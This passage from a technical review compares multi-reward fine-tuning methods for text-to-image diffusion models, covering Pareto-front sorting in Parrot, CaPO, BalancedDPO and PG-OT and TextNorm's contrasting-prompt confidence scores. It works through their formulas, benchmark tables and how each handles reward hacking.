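### How quickly the front fills up

With more rewards, it gets easier for an image to be best at something. Let $E(n,k)$ be the average number of images on the front when $k$ independent rewards score $n$ images without ties. Take the image with the lowest score on the last reward. It can't dominate any other image, so removing it leaves the front of the other $n-1$ images unchanged. It is on the front itself only if no image dominates it on the remaining $k-1$ rewards, which happens with probability $E(n,k-1)/n$. Therefore

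$$E(n,k)=E(n-1,k)+\frac{E(n,k-1)}{n},\qquad E(n,1)=E(1,k)=1$$

For two rewards this gives $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$. For a batch of 16 images, the averages are:

| Independent rewards | Images on the front, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 11.9 |

If the five rewards that Zhao and colleagues used for MARBLE were independent, sorting would discard only about four images in 16. The front would be smaller if the rewards tended to agree and larger if they conflicted.

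Adding a reward also never takes an image off the front, except when scores tie exactly. An image that no other image dominated before still can't be dominated, because dominance now requires one more condition. A third reward made of random numbers would therefore raise the average front from 3.4 images to 6.5 and keep all the earlier members. Taking the minimum has the opposite effect, since each added reward can only lower an image's score.

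### Training only on the front

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early method of this kind. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with policy gradients on four rewards, for aesthetics, human preference, match to the prompt (CLIP) and positive sentiment. Parrot puts a tag for one reward in front of the prompt, generates a batch, scores it on all four rewards and finds the Pareto front. Dominated images get a reward of zero. Each image on the front gets its raw score on the tagged reward, and Parrot divides the sum of the updates by the number of images on the front. It then repeats this for the other three tags. After training, the prompt carries all four tags, or only some of them if the user wants to favour those rewards.

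In the shop sign example, Image 1 would receive the largest update under the preference tag, with a weight of 0.9, and Image 4 would receive none. Using the raw score also makes the update depend on the size of the lead, which the sorting ignored.

Lee and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of the images in batches of 256 were on the Pareto front. If the four rewards were independent, about 17% would be, so the rewards probably conflicted a little.

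Training only the generator with Parrot raised the aesthetic score from 0.576 to 0.707, the preference score from 0.193 to 0.334 and the CLIP score from 0.232 to 0.251, while sentiment barely changed. Training with DPOK, another policy-gradient method, on an equal-weight sum of the rewards changed none of the four scores by more than 0.006. Pareto sorting alone can't explain a gap that large, because the equal-weight sum had hardly trained the generator. In a closer comparison, on prompts naming common animals, Parrot got better aesthetic and CLIP scores with the sorting step than without it, but the paper shows these results only in a plot.

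The complete Parrot system also trains a language model to rewrite the prompt. Human raters saw images from five systems for each of 100 prompts and chose the complete Parrot most often on all four qualities, including how well the image matched the prompt. Yet its CLIP score against the user's original prompt was 0.167, well below the untuned generator's 0.232. The study doesn't separate the effect of sorting from that of the rewritten prompts.

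*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied Pareto sorting to GRPO for images that contain text. It kept the upper and lower fronts of each group of 16 images and gave all other images an advantage of zero. This raised the share of correctly rendered English text to 73.8%, from 72.5% with a weighted sum of the rewards.

### Pairs from the upper and lower fronts

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected image for each prompt, and the two fronts are a natural place to look for them. This is the approach of CaPO, which Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, developed at Google. (Kyungmin Lee led this work and Seung Hyun Lee led Parrot, but the two teams overlap.)

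CaPO starts by generating 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts with the pretrained model. It then replaces each raw score with an expected win rate against the other images for the same prompt:

$$w(x_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big)$$

Four images with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 get win rates of 0.15, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85. If the top score were 30 instead of 3, its win rate would rise only to 1. With three rewards, exploiting one can therefore raise an image's average win rate by at most 1/6 compared with winning half its comparisons on that reward.

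Next, CaPO sorts the images on their three win rates. It takes preferred images from the upper front and rejected images from the lower front. The description suggests that images on both fronts are removed only from the preferred set, in which case Image 1 would count as a rejected image. That would improve on Parrot, but only if the hacked image scores badly enough on the other rewards that it does not dominate any other image.

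The loss compares the pair's average win rates, $\bar w(x^+)$ and $\bar w(x^-)$, with what the generator has learned. With $\Delta(x)$ defined as for DPO (the fine-tuned model's error on $x$ minus the frozen copy's), the loss is

$$\Big(\bar w(x^+)-\bar w(x^-)+\lambda\,[\Delta(x^+)-\Delta(x^-)]\Big)^2$$

DPO keeps widening the learned difference between the two images, whereas CaPO's loss reaches zero once that difference matches the difference in win rate. Swapping $x^+$ and $x^-$ only flips the sign inside the square, so the labels "preferred" and "rejected" have no effect on a CaPO update. Sorting therefore only selects the training pairs, while an equal-weight average determines which image in each pair the generator moves towards.

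Converting scores to win rates doesn't fully equalize the rewards either. CaPO uses MPS for human preference, VILA for aesthetics and VQAScore for match to the prompt. VQAScore is the probability a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked if the image shows the prompt. It has no built-in preference formula, so Lee and colleagues set the win rate of a score $s$ against $s'$ to $s/(s+s')$. Images from SDXL, one of their two generators, average 0.826. Against an image with that score, a perfect score of 1 gives a win rate of only 0.55, while a one-point lead on VILA's ten-point scale gives 0.73. VQAScore therefore penalizes a poor match to the prompt much more than it rewards a perfect one.

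These are the win rates against untuned SDXL, as measured by the three rewards used in training:

| How CaPO combined the rewards | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst image by summed win rates | 61.2% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Merging three models trained on one reward each | 59.4% | 52.8% | 77.6% |
| Pairs from the two fronts | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |

Choosing pairs from the fronts is slightly better than choosing them by the sum. Sorting also helped with the ordinary DPO loss, where the labels do matter, raising the VILA win rate from 71.9% to 78.6% and the other two win rates by about one point. CaPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.68 to 0.71 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, colours and positions and was not used in training.

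People saw a much smaller improvement. Five raters judged each of 200 pairs, and CaPO's images won 54.5% of the votes against untuned SDXL. The VILA win rate was 29.2 points above 50% and the human win rate was 4.5 points above it, a proxy–gold gap of nearly 25 points. The gap was about 7 points for MPS and close to zero for VQAScore. CaPO also won 52.0% of the votes against a version of SDXL that other researchers had trained with DPO on human choices, but with about 1,000 votes, that result could easily be due to chance.

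### One vote per reward model

BalancedDPO, by Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BalancedDPO*, starts from existing pairs of images in the Pick-a-Pic dataset and discards the human labels. Four scorers (HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor) each vote $s_k=1$ if they score the first image at least as high as the second, and $s_k=-1$ otherwise. The label is

$$s=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\Big)$$

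and ordinary DPO then trains on the majority's choice. Every 100 steps, BalancedDPO replaces the frozen reference copy with the current model.

Four voters can split two against two. The formula then gives $s=0$, so the pair contributes nothing to training. According to the accompanying text, however, anything short of a majority gets −1, which would make the second image the winner. The difference could matter, since four scorers voting independently at random would tie on 37.5% of pairs.

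A vote protects well against a single inflated score, because the score counts as one vote however large it is, and the other rewards can outvote it. But they can just as easily outvote a reward that correctly penalizes a serious flaw. If an image is slightly better than another on three rewards but loses on a fourth because it contains a badly misspelled sign, it still wins three votes to one. A weighted sum would account for how bad the spelling is.

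Like averaging, voting doesn't remove errors that the voters share. If three scorers each pick the better image 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% when they always make the same mistakes. BalancedDPO's four CLIP-based voters probably share many errors, which would limit the benefit of voting.

Tamboli and colleagues compared voting with other ways of labelling the same pairs. The table gives win rates against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

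| Labels from | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Sum of standardized scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| One scorer drawn at random each step | 83.8% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 38.0% |
| CLIP alone | 11.5% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| PickScore alone | 80.5% | 58.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

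Voting beats every sum, mostly because of the CLIP column, but some of the other rows are hard to believe. Training on PickScore's labels produced a model that lost to the original model on PickScore, and training on CLIP's labels improved CLIP much less than voting did. These runs may have been too short or too noisy to compare the labelling rules fairly.

The moving reference copy also produced much of the gain. With a fixed reference, voting won only 63.0% on HPS and 47.1% on PickScore. On SDXL, the model trained by vote won 98% on HPS but only 44% on aesthetics, apparently because the aesthetic predictor was outvoted too often.

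The win rates make the change in the images look larger than it was. Each model made five images per prompt, and only the highest score on each metric counted, so a model could win on HPS with one image and on CLIP with another. The average scores moved by 0.28 standard deviations for HPS, less than 0.2 for CLIP and aesthetics, and 0.02 for PickScore. All four metrics were also used for voting in training, and there were no human ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure the proxy–gold gap.

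### A separate target for each prompt

Parrot, CaPO and BalancedDPO all pick images to train on. PG-OT (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*) instead uses the Pareto front as a target and backpropagates through the rewards to move other images towards it.

The method is based on the observation that prompts differ in how high a good image can score. Ba and colleagues argue that ordinary training ignores this, because it minimizes $C-\sum_k w_kR_k(x)$ with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. They conclude that training pushes the scores for some prompts above the highest that an acceptable image could earn. The constant drops out of the gradient, so it doesn't cause the problem itself. But the loss keeps decreasing as scores rise, without limit, and a target for each prompt sets a score at which training can stop.

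Before training, PG-OT generates 50 images for each prompt with the untuned generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and stores the Pareto front of their scores. During the offline phase, it generates new images and selects those that the stored front dominates. Optimal transport then divides these images among the points on the front so that every point gets its share and the total squared distance between scores, which is the loss, is as small as possible. Because the untuned generator has already reached the target scores, they are much less likely to come from hacked images.

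In the later online phase, the targets for each image are the other current images that dominate it. With only one image to move, the optimal transport problem has a single solution, so the loss is the average squared distance to those images. In the shop sign example, Image 5 would move towards the average of Images 2, 3 and 4, which scores 0.57 for preference and 0.67 for text, and Image 4 would move towards Image 2. No image would move towards Image 1 because it dominates none of them, and its bad text would not be corrected because no image dominates it.

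### Strong and weak rewards

Ba and colleagues give weak reward models as the other cause of hacking. They measured how often four models agreed with human choices on two datasets. CLIP agreed 60.30% of the time, HPS 72.88%, ICT 87.58% and HP 88.47%. ICT rates how much of the prompt's content an image shows, and HP predicts human preference. Ba and colleagues call ICT and HP strong and the other two weak. Both strong models and one of the datasets, Pick-High, come from the same group's earlier paper, *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, so the comparison probably favors those models.

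Training on CLIP alone raised some rewards but eventually lowered others. After 200 steps, CLIP had gained 3.40% and the two preference scores, HPS and HP, had hardly changed. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.27% and ICT 6.16%, but HPS was down 2.78% and HP 4.38%.

PG-OT starts with four rewards (HPS, CLIP, ICT and HP) and removes the weak ones when they start to damage the images. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares current images with examples of the damage each reward tends to cause, such as vertical stripes for HPS and blurred texture for CLIP. If it finds damage, PG-OT drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the main run, it dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, so the online phase began at step 800 with only ICT and HP. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases.

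Using four rewards and a separate Pareto front for each prompt did not prevent visible damage within 200 steps. An earlier version of the paper, *Strong Reward Only*, concludes that optimizing several rewards does not in itself prevent reward hacking, and that success depends on how reliable each reward model is.

The evidence fits the first half of that conclusion better than the division into strong and weak models. HPS was the more accurate of the two weak models, but it caused damage 400 steps before CLIP did. Ba and colleagues also tracked the scores for one prompt on which experts saw HPS-type damage from step 200 onwards. Between steps 100 and 500, the weak models' average scores fell, HPS by 12% and CLIP by 45%, while the strong models' scores rose, ICT by 11% and HP very slightly. At least on that prompt, only the weak models' scores reflected the damage.

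Ba and colleagues introduce two rates to measure the balance between rewards. Both compare each new image with the untuned generator's image for the same prompt. The joint domination rate is the share of new images that dominate the old one, and the joint collapse rate is the share that the old one dominates. If training changed nothing and the rewards were independent, both rates would be 6.25% with four rewards and 25% with two.

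| Training | ICT wins | HP wins | CLIP wins | HPS wins | Joint domination, ICT and HP | Joint domination, all four | Joint collapse, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.45% | 90.26% | 44.30% | 57.29% | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| Best weighted sum | 50.80% | 56.43% | 46.51% | 86.03% | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Equal merge of four models | 50.55% | 54.17% | 42.16% | 81.92% | 27.02% | 11.15% | 3.74% |
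| PG-OT | 56.43% | 85.23% | 43.63% | 61.70% | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

"Best" here means the lowest joint collapse rate among the four weightings tested. PG-OT has the best joint rates, and its main result is a joint win rate on ICT and HP about 11 points higher than that of training on HP alone. That lead looks doubtful because the figures for HP alone seem inconsistent. If 90.26% of images win on HP and 52.45% win on ICT, at least 42.71% must win on both, yet the table gives 36.15%. Unless ties count differently in different columns, one of these figures is wrong. In the other rows, the joint rate is close to the product of the two win rates. For HP alone, that product is 47.3%, almost the same as PG-OT's joint rate.

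Removing bad rewards seems to have mattered more than selecting images by the Pareto front. With only the offline phase and no GPT-4o checks, joint domination on all four rewards was 7.35% and joint collapse was 7.23%, both worse than for the weighted sum. Adding the checks raised joint domination to 14.89% and lowered joint collapse to 4.29%. GPT-4o receives the images themselves, so its checks add information that the four scores don't contain.

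Human raters preferred PG-OT to the weighted sum in 79.57% of comparisons, to the untuned generator in 76.34% and to HP alone in 61.29%. The study used ten annotators and 300 prompts, but every published percentage is a multiple of 1/93, which suggests that each is based on only 93 judgements. The margin of error for the comparison with HP alone would then be about ten points. The weighted sum did no better against PG-OT than the untuned generator did, even though it had won 86% of comparisons on HPS, so its higher scores may not have brought any visible improvement.

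### Conflict between rewards and errors they share

Dominance and voting were designed for rewards that conflict, but the four images from the ensemble example show how both methods handle rewards that are wrong. On the example's three rewards, the garish Image A scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3; B scored 0.6 on all three; C scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7; and D, the six-fingered portrait, scored 0.8 on all three.

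D dominates B and C, but no image dominates A because it has the top score on the first reward. The Pareto front is therefore A and D, the two images with inflated scores, and Parrot would train on only those two. A majority vote handles A better, since A loses to both B and C by two votes to one, but D still wins against every other image.

Suppose the developer now adds a hand detector that gives D a score of 0 and the other three images a score of 1. D's minimum score drops to 0 and its mean to 0.6, below B's 0.70 and C's 0.725, so either ensemble rule would now reject it. Under Pareto sorting, B and C join the front, but D stays on it. In a majority vote, D still beats B and C by three votes to one. PG-OT would no longer move B and C towards D, but it would not correct D. A veto like the one in Ban and colleagues' recipe is therefore safer than adding another reward to a Pareto sort or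 a vote when only one reward can detect a defect.

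## Confidence scores from contrasting prompts

The methods so far score an image only against the prompt that produced it. A reward model can also score the image against any other text, which shows whether a high score is specific to the original prompt. If a picture gets 1.4 for "two dogs" and 1.3 for "three dogs", the 1.4 is weak evidence that it shows two dogs. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) turned this check into a reward called TextNorm in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*.

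### A softmax over prompts

Let $p_0$ be the original prompt, $p_1,\dots,p_m$ the contrasting prompts, and $r(p,x)$ the reward model's score for image $x$ with prompt $p$. TextNorm replaces the raw score $r(p_0,x)$ with

$$s(x)=\frac{e^{r(p_0,x)/\tau}}{e^{r(p_0,x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(p_j,x)/\tau}}$$

This is a softmax, the usual way of turning a list of scores into shares that add up to one. The temperature $\tau>0$ sets how large a difference in score must be to matter. Kim and colleagues treat the original prompt's share as the reward model's confidence in its score.

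Take two images for the prompt "two dogs", with three contrasting prompts and a temperature of 0.5:

| Image | "two dogs" | "three dogs" | "four dogs" | "two cats" | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.76 |

For Image 1, the four exponentials are 16.4, 13.5, 7.4 and 0.4, and 16.4 is 44% of their sum. For Image 2, they are 7.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1, and 7.4 is 76% of the sum. Image 1's raw score is 0.4 points higher, but TextNorm ranks Image 2 higher because Image 1 scores almost as high for three dogs as for two.

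A little algebra shows what the formula rewards. It is the same as

$$s(x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(p_0,x)-M(x)}{\tau}\right),\qquad M(x)=\tau\log\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(p_j,x)/\tau}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. $M(x)$ is a smoothed maximum of the contrasting scores, never lower than the highest of them. For Image 1 it is 1.53, so the original prompt trails by 0.13. For Image 2 it is 0.43, and the original prompt leads by 0.57. TextNorm therefore ranks images of one prompt by that lead, and the raw score counts only as part of it.

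The temperature $\tau$ changes how far apart the confidence scores are. At $\tau=2$, the two images get 0.32 and 0.38, both close to the 0.25 that four equal scores would give. At $\tau=0.1$, they get 0.72 and 0.9998. As the temperature approaches zero, the formula becomes a pass–fail test of whether the original prompt has the highest score.

The right temperature also depends on the reward model's scale. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, ImageReward scored two images for the same prompt 0.800 and 1.453, while PickScore scored them 0.227 and 0.208. At a temperature of 0.5, a difference of 0.02 changes the exponentiated score by only about 4%, so a temperature that suits ImageReward would leave PickScore's normalized scores nearly equal.

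### Where the contrasting prompts come from

Ideally the sum would include every text that means something different from the prompt, but there are infinitely many. Kim and colleagues include only prompts with similar wording but a different meaning. They argue that a text unrelated to the prompt in both wording and meaning rarely scores high, so leaving it out hardly changes the sum.

For simple prompts, a rule generates the contrasting prompts. If the prompt describes three deer, the rule changes the number of deer. For more complicated prompts, GPT-4 writes the alternatives. Its instructions include examples of common failures in eight categories, such as counting, colours, spatial relations and text. For a sign that should read "Diffusion", one alternative is a sign misspelled "Difision". For an umbrella on top of a spoon, the alternatives put the umbrella to the left or right of the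 spoon, or leave out one object.

Some of these examples are questionable. The contrasting prompt "An umbrella." also describes a correct picture of an umbrella on a spoon, so matching it can lower that picture's confidence score. For "A blue bird and a brown bear", one contrasting prompt describes a blue bear and a brown bear with "no bird in sight". A reward model that mostly matches words could give that prompt a high score because the picture contains a bird.

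Unrelated prompts can make the ranking of images worse. Scores for "a colourful abstract painting" vary from image to image for reasons unrelated to how many dogs each image shows. TextNorm subtracts that variation from the score for "two dogs", which probably makes the ranking noisier. Even if the unrelated prompts have only a tiny share of the softmax, they can change which image ranks first.

The score also depends on the number of contrasting prompts, $m$. If a reward model gives every prompt the same reward, the score is $1/(m+1)$. The examples for GPT-4 include 2 alternatives for the "Diffusion" sign and 20 for a heart made of chocolate, so the score would then be 0.33 for the sign and 0.05 for the heart. TextNorm scores are therefore safer for comparing images of the same prompt than images of different prompts.

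### The TIA2 benchmark

To test the idea, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment). It has 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images for each of 550 prompts, 27,500 in total. Three people labelled each image as good or bad but could skip hard cases, and an image counts as good if at least two of them labelled it good. The raters judged first of all whether the image matched the prompt, and marked it down for poor quality only if the quality affected the match.

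The prompts come in three sets. The comprehensive set has 100 varied prompts, mostly from existing collections. The counting set has 150 prompts, for one to six of each of 25 kinds of object, and the composition set has 300, one for each pair of those kinds. About 42% of all the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were good. In the comprehensive set, the share was 91% for colour prompts but 14% for spatial relations and 0.4% for written text, such as the words on a sign.

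The main measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a good image scores higher than a bad one for the same prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gives 1.

| Prompt set | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Counting | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Composition | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |

The improvement was larger among the top-ranked images, which matter most for training. Average precision among the five highest-scoring images per prompt rose from 0.711 with PickScore to 0.877 with TextNorm on the counting set, and from 0.848 to 0.944 on the composition set.

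These comparisons flatter the contrasting prompts, because TextNorm in the table is also an ensemble. Kim and colleagues normalize ImageReward and PickScore separately and then combine the two results. They use the mean on the composition set and the variance penalty, applied to the normalized scores, on the other two. Their ablation, which averages over all the prompts, separates the steps:

| Scorer | AUROC |
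|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore, normalized with random prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore, normalized with GPT-4's prompts | 0.780 |
| The same, in an ensemble with ImageReward | 0.822 |

Well-chosen contrasting prompts raise PickScore by 0.016, and the ensemble step adds another 0.042. Random prompts lower PickScore by 0.123. The ablation does not include an ensemble of the raw scores, so part of the final gain may be achievable without contrasting prompts.

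The variance penalty can explain only part of that gain. On the composition set, which has 300 of the 550 prompts, TextNorm uses the plain mean, so normalization and averaging alone put its AUROC 0.059 above PickScore's.

However, the ablation understates what the contrasting prompts do for counting. Kim and colleagues published results for every prompt, and averaging them by the number of objects gives:

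| Objects requested | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Four | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Five | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Six | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

For six objects, both reward models are close to guessing, yet the TextNorm score built from them reaches 0.76, which a plain average of their scores would be unlikely to reach. The reward models apparently respond to the number of objects, but other differences between images affect their scores much more. Comparing "six" with "five" on the same image makes the response to number easier to detect. ImageReward may also have gained more from normalization than PickScore did, in which case some of the gain attributed to the ensemble in the ablation is due to normalization.

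TextNorm did worse than either reward model when the prompt asked for a single object. For one automobile, its AUROC was 0.08, compared with 1.00 for PickScore, so it ranked nearly every bad image above the good ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1 can probably draw one car reliably, which would leave only a few bad images for calculating the AUROC, but the drop appears for many objects, including cups, ships and laptops.

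### Human comparisons

Kim and colleagues then used TextNorm as a reward for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The simplest test was best-of-n selection from 16, 64 or 256 images. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 100 images per prompt, kept the ten with the highest scores and trained on them, weighting each image by its score. For reinforcement learning, they used DDPO, a policy-gradient method older than GRPO. Both fine-tuning methods used only ten prompts from each of the three sets.

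Three people evaluated the fine-tuned generators by comparing 60 pairs of four-image sets, and they could call a tie. The table shows how often they preferred TextNorm's images and how often the competing method's. It also includes the separate best-of-256 comparison.

| Method | Rival | Match to prompt: wins / losses | Image quality: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | ImageReward | 45% / 11% | 21% / 11% |
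| Best-of-256 | PickScore | 30% / 15% | 9% / 24% |
| Supervised | Original generator | 32% / 16% | 16% / 11% |
| Supervised | ImageReward | 45% / 24% | 24% / 16% |
| Supervised | PickScore | 32% / 16% | 19% / 13% |
| Reinforcement learning | Original generator | 51% / 15% | 21% / 33% |
| Reinforcement learning | ImageReward | 51% / 29% | 18% / 36% |
| Reinforcement learning | PickScore | 42% / 25% | 10% / 47% |

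With supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on match to the prompt, and its images looked at least as good. Reinforcement learning also improved the match but lowered image quality. On quality, raters preferred even the untuned generator to TextNorm more often than the reverse, and TextNorm lost to PickScore nearly five times as often as it won.

Kim and colleagues suspect that their benchmark is the reason. The raters who labelled TIA2 judged mainly how well images matched the prompt, and the team had used those labels to tune TextNorm. Reinforcement learning optimizes harder than supervised fine-tuning, so it may have pushed the model further towards matching the prompt at the expense of image quality.

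Tuning can't fully explain the loss of image quality. It covered only the temperature and the weight of the variance penalty, and Kim and colleagues describe it as light. It is hard to see how those two numbers could make a reward ignore quality. The loss also appeared without any training. When each method picked from 64 images, raters preferred the quality of TextNorm's choice in 17% of comparisons and PickScore's in 19%. With 256 images, the figures were 9% and 24%. The softmax itself is a simpler explanation.

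### Bonuses that cancel

The following argument is an inference from the formula, which Kim and colleagues don't make. Suppose the reward model's score has a part $a(p,x)$ that depends on how well the image fits the prompt and a part $b(x)$ that depends on the image alone:

$$r(p,x)=a(p,x)+b(x)$$

The factor $e^{b(x)/\tau}$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

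$$s(x)=\frac{e^{a(p_0,x)/\tau}}{e^{a(p_0,x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{a(p_j,x)/\tau}}$$

For example, a glossy finish might add 0.8 to Image 2's score for every prompt. Its scores would become 1.8, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2, but TextNorm would still give it 0.76. A generator therefore can't increase its TextNorm reward by adding gloss that raises every score by the same amount, however large that amount is.

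The softmax therefore removes the part of a shared error that doesn't depend on the prompt, which no average, minimum or disagreement penalty can do.

However, $b(x)$ also contains real quality. The softmax removes bonuses for sharp focus, which people want, along with bonuses for oversaturated colour, which they don't. This fits the earlier result that scores alone can't separate true quality from shared error. It also fits the human comparisons, where the images matched their prompts better but looked worse once the optimization was strong enough. Some incentive for quality should survive, because a badly blurred dog is harder to recognize as a dog.

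If all three reward models overrate the six-fingered portrait because it is polished, TextNorm removes that advantage, and the portrait no longer outscores plainer pictures. But it also removes any penalty for the extra finger that is the same for every prompt, so training doesn't push the generator to draw a normal hand. A contrasting prompt that mentions six fingers could restore the penalty, provided the reward model can distinguish six fingers from five.

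Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, derive the same cancellation for reward model training. If a training pair consists of one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, any part of the reward that depends only on the image cancels out of the loss, so the model can lower its loss only by learning which caption fits.

Real biases won't cancel exactly, because they can change with the prompt. Mannering and colleagues repeated their test of attractive faces with four kinds of caption: empty, constant, template-based and written by a language model. PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 gave more attractive faces higher scores with all four. Much of this bias therefore comes from the image and should cancel. But the language model's captions tended to weaken the bias, and eliminated it for ImageReward, so some of it depends on the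 text. Contrasting prompts that change only one detail should cancel more of the bias than prompts with very different wording. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the attractiveness bias TextNorm removes.

Cancellation would be most useful when a reward for looks overrides an explicit request. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows an example where HPSv3 scored a colour image higher even though the prompt asked for black and white. Training a generator's sampling settings on HPSv3 often raised its win rate on HPSv3 but lowered it with Gemini as the judge. With "a colour image" as a contrasting prompt, the colour picture's general appeal would count equally for both prompts and cancel out, so its score would depend on the mismatch with the original prompt.

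A developer can restore the incentive for quality by adding a separate quality reward, as Kim and colleagues suggest. The recipe by Ban and colleagues does this, with yes/no questions in place of the softmax. However, an ordinary preference model brings its image-only biases back into the sum along with its quality signal. The softmax only keeps the prompt-matching term from adding to those biases.

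### Reward models that can't tell the prompts apart

TextNorm depends on the reward model responding to the difference between the prompts. Su and colleagues tested this by having several reward models score each image with a correct and an incorrect caption. The table shows how often the correct caption got the higher score, where chance is 50%. Winoground's captions describe the same things in different arrangements, and WhatsUp tests the positions of objects. The last row is a vision-language model without preference training, and its score for a caption is the probability that it answers yes when asked if the image fits the caption.

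| Model | Added detail | Swapped attributes | Winoground | WhatsUp | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 96.1% | 83.9% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 81.6% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv3 | 79.9% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.3% | 95.7% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

ImageReward and PickScore, the two models in TextNorm's ensemble, usually detect when a caption includes something that isn't in the image. Their accuracy on positions is close to chance, so contrasting "left of" with "right of" will mostly produce noise. Averaging their scores wouldn't help much when neither model can distinguish the positions.

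The counting figures don't necessarily contradict TextNorm's success on five and six objects, because the two tests measure different things. Su and colleagues require the correct caption to score highest. TextNorm only needs a prompt's lead over contrasting prompts to be larger on images that match it than on images that don't. If a reward model has a bias that adds half a point to "five" on every image, it will often fail the caption test on images of six objects, yet the lead of "six" over "five" can still be higher on those images than on others. The images and questions also differ between the two tests, and PickScore got 73.8% on CountBench, another counting test.

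The last row suggests building TextNorm on a vision-language model instead of ImageReward and PickScore. TextNorm relies on a model's ability to compare prompts, which preference training seems to weaken, so the best model for this may not be the best one for judging quality.

### Saturation, cost and newer generators

A TextNorm score can't go above 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.88, two points give 0.98 and three points give 0.998. This limits how much the generator can gain by raising the score for one prompt, which a raw reward does not. Training by backpropagation also loses its signal as the score nears 1, because the gradient with respect to the lead is $s(1-s)/\tau$. That is 0.37 for Image 2 but only 0.02 at a score of 0.99.

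With GRPO, saturation can have the opposite effect. When scores cluster near 1, the tiny differences left within a group still produce full-strength updates, which can lead to the "illusory advantage" that Wang and colleagues describe. Normalizing across the whole batch would help only while the scores for other prompts still vary.

Each contrasting prompt also requires another score from each reward model for every image. With 20 contrasting prompts and two reward models, one image needs 42 scores instead of two. For PickScore, computing 21 scores takes less than 21 times the computation of one, because CLIP encodes images and texts separately and the developer can reuse both sets of vectors. The contrasting prompts have to be written only once per training prompt.

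The benchmark results are probably a little too favourable, since Kim and colleagues chose the temperature and the penalty weight by average precision on TIA2 itself. With so few settings and 27,500 images, the effect should be small. A bigger concern is the narrow range of the training experiments. Thirty prompts, mostly about simple objects and numbers, are little evidence of how the method would handle the long and varied requests that people make.

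There seems to be no published test of TextNorm on a generator newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1. Results on newer generators could be quite different, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 made many of the mistakes that contrasting prompts catch well, such as missing objects and wrong counts. TextNorm helps least with visual quality, and *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* argues that the aim of optimization has shifted to this from matching the prompt as generators have improved.

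The closest tests on newer generators use related methods. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward that compares the prompt with an empty one. Su and colleagues moved the contrast into the reward model's training by mixing about 37,000 pairs of captions for the same image with about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs. Their model therefore has to score each image only once.

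Using this reward model to select the best of 50 images from FLUX.1-Schnell gave a score of 78.1% on GenEval, which checks whether images match the objects, colours and positions in the prompt. The next-best reward model gave 75.7%. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this reward model also gave the best GenEval results. GenEval doesn't measure whether people find the images better looking.

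## Rewards computed as a difference between two prompts

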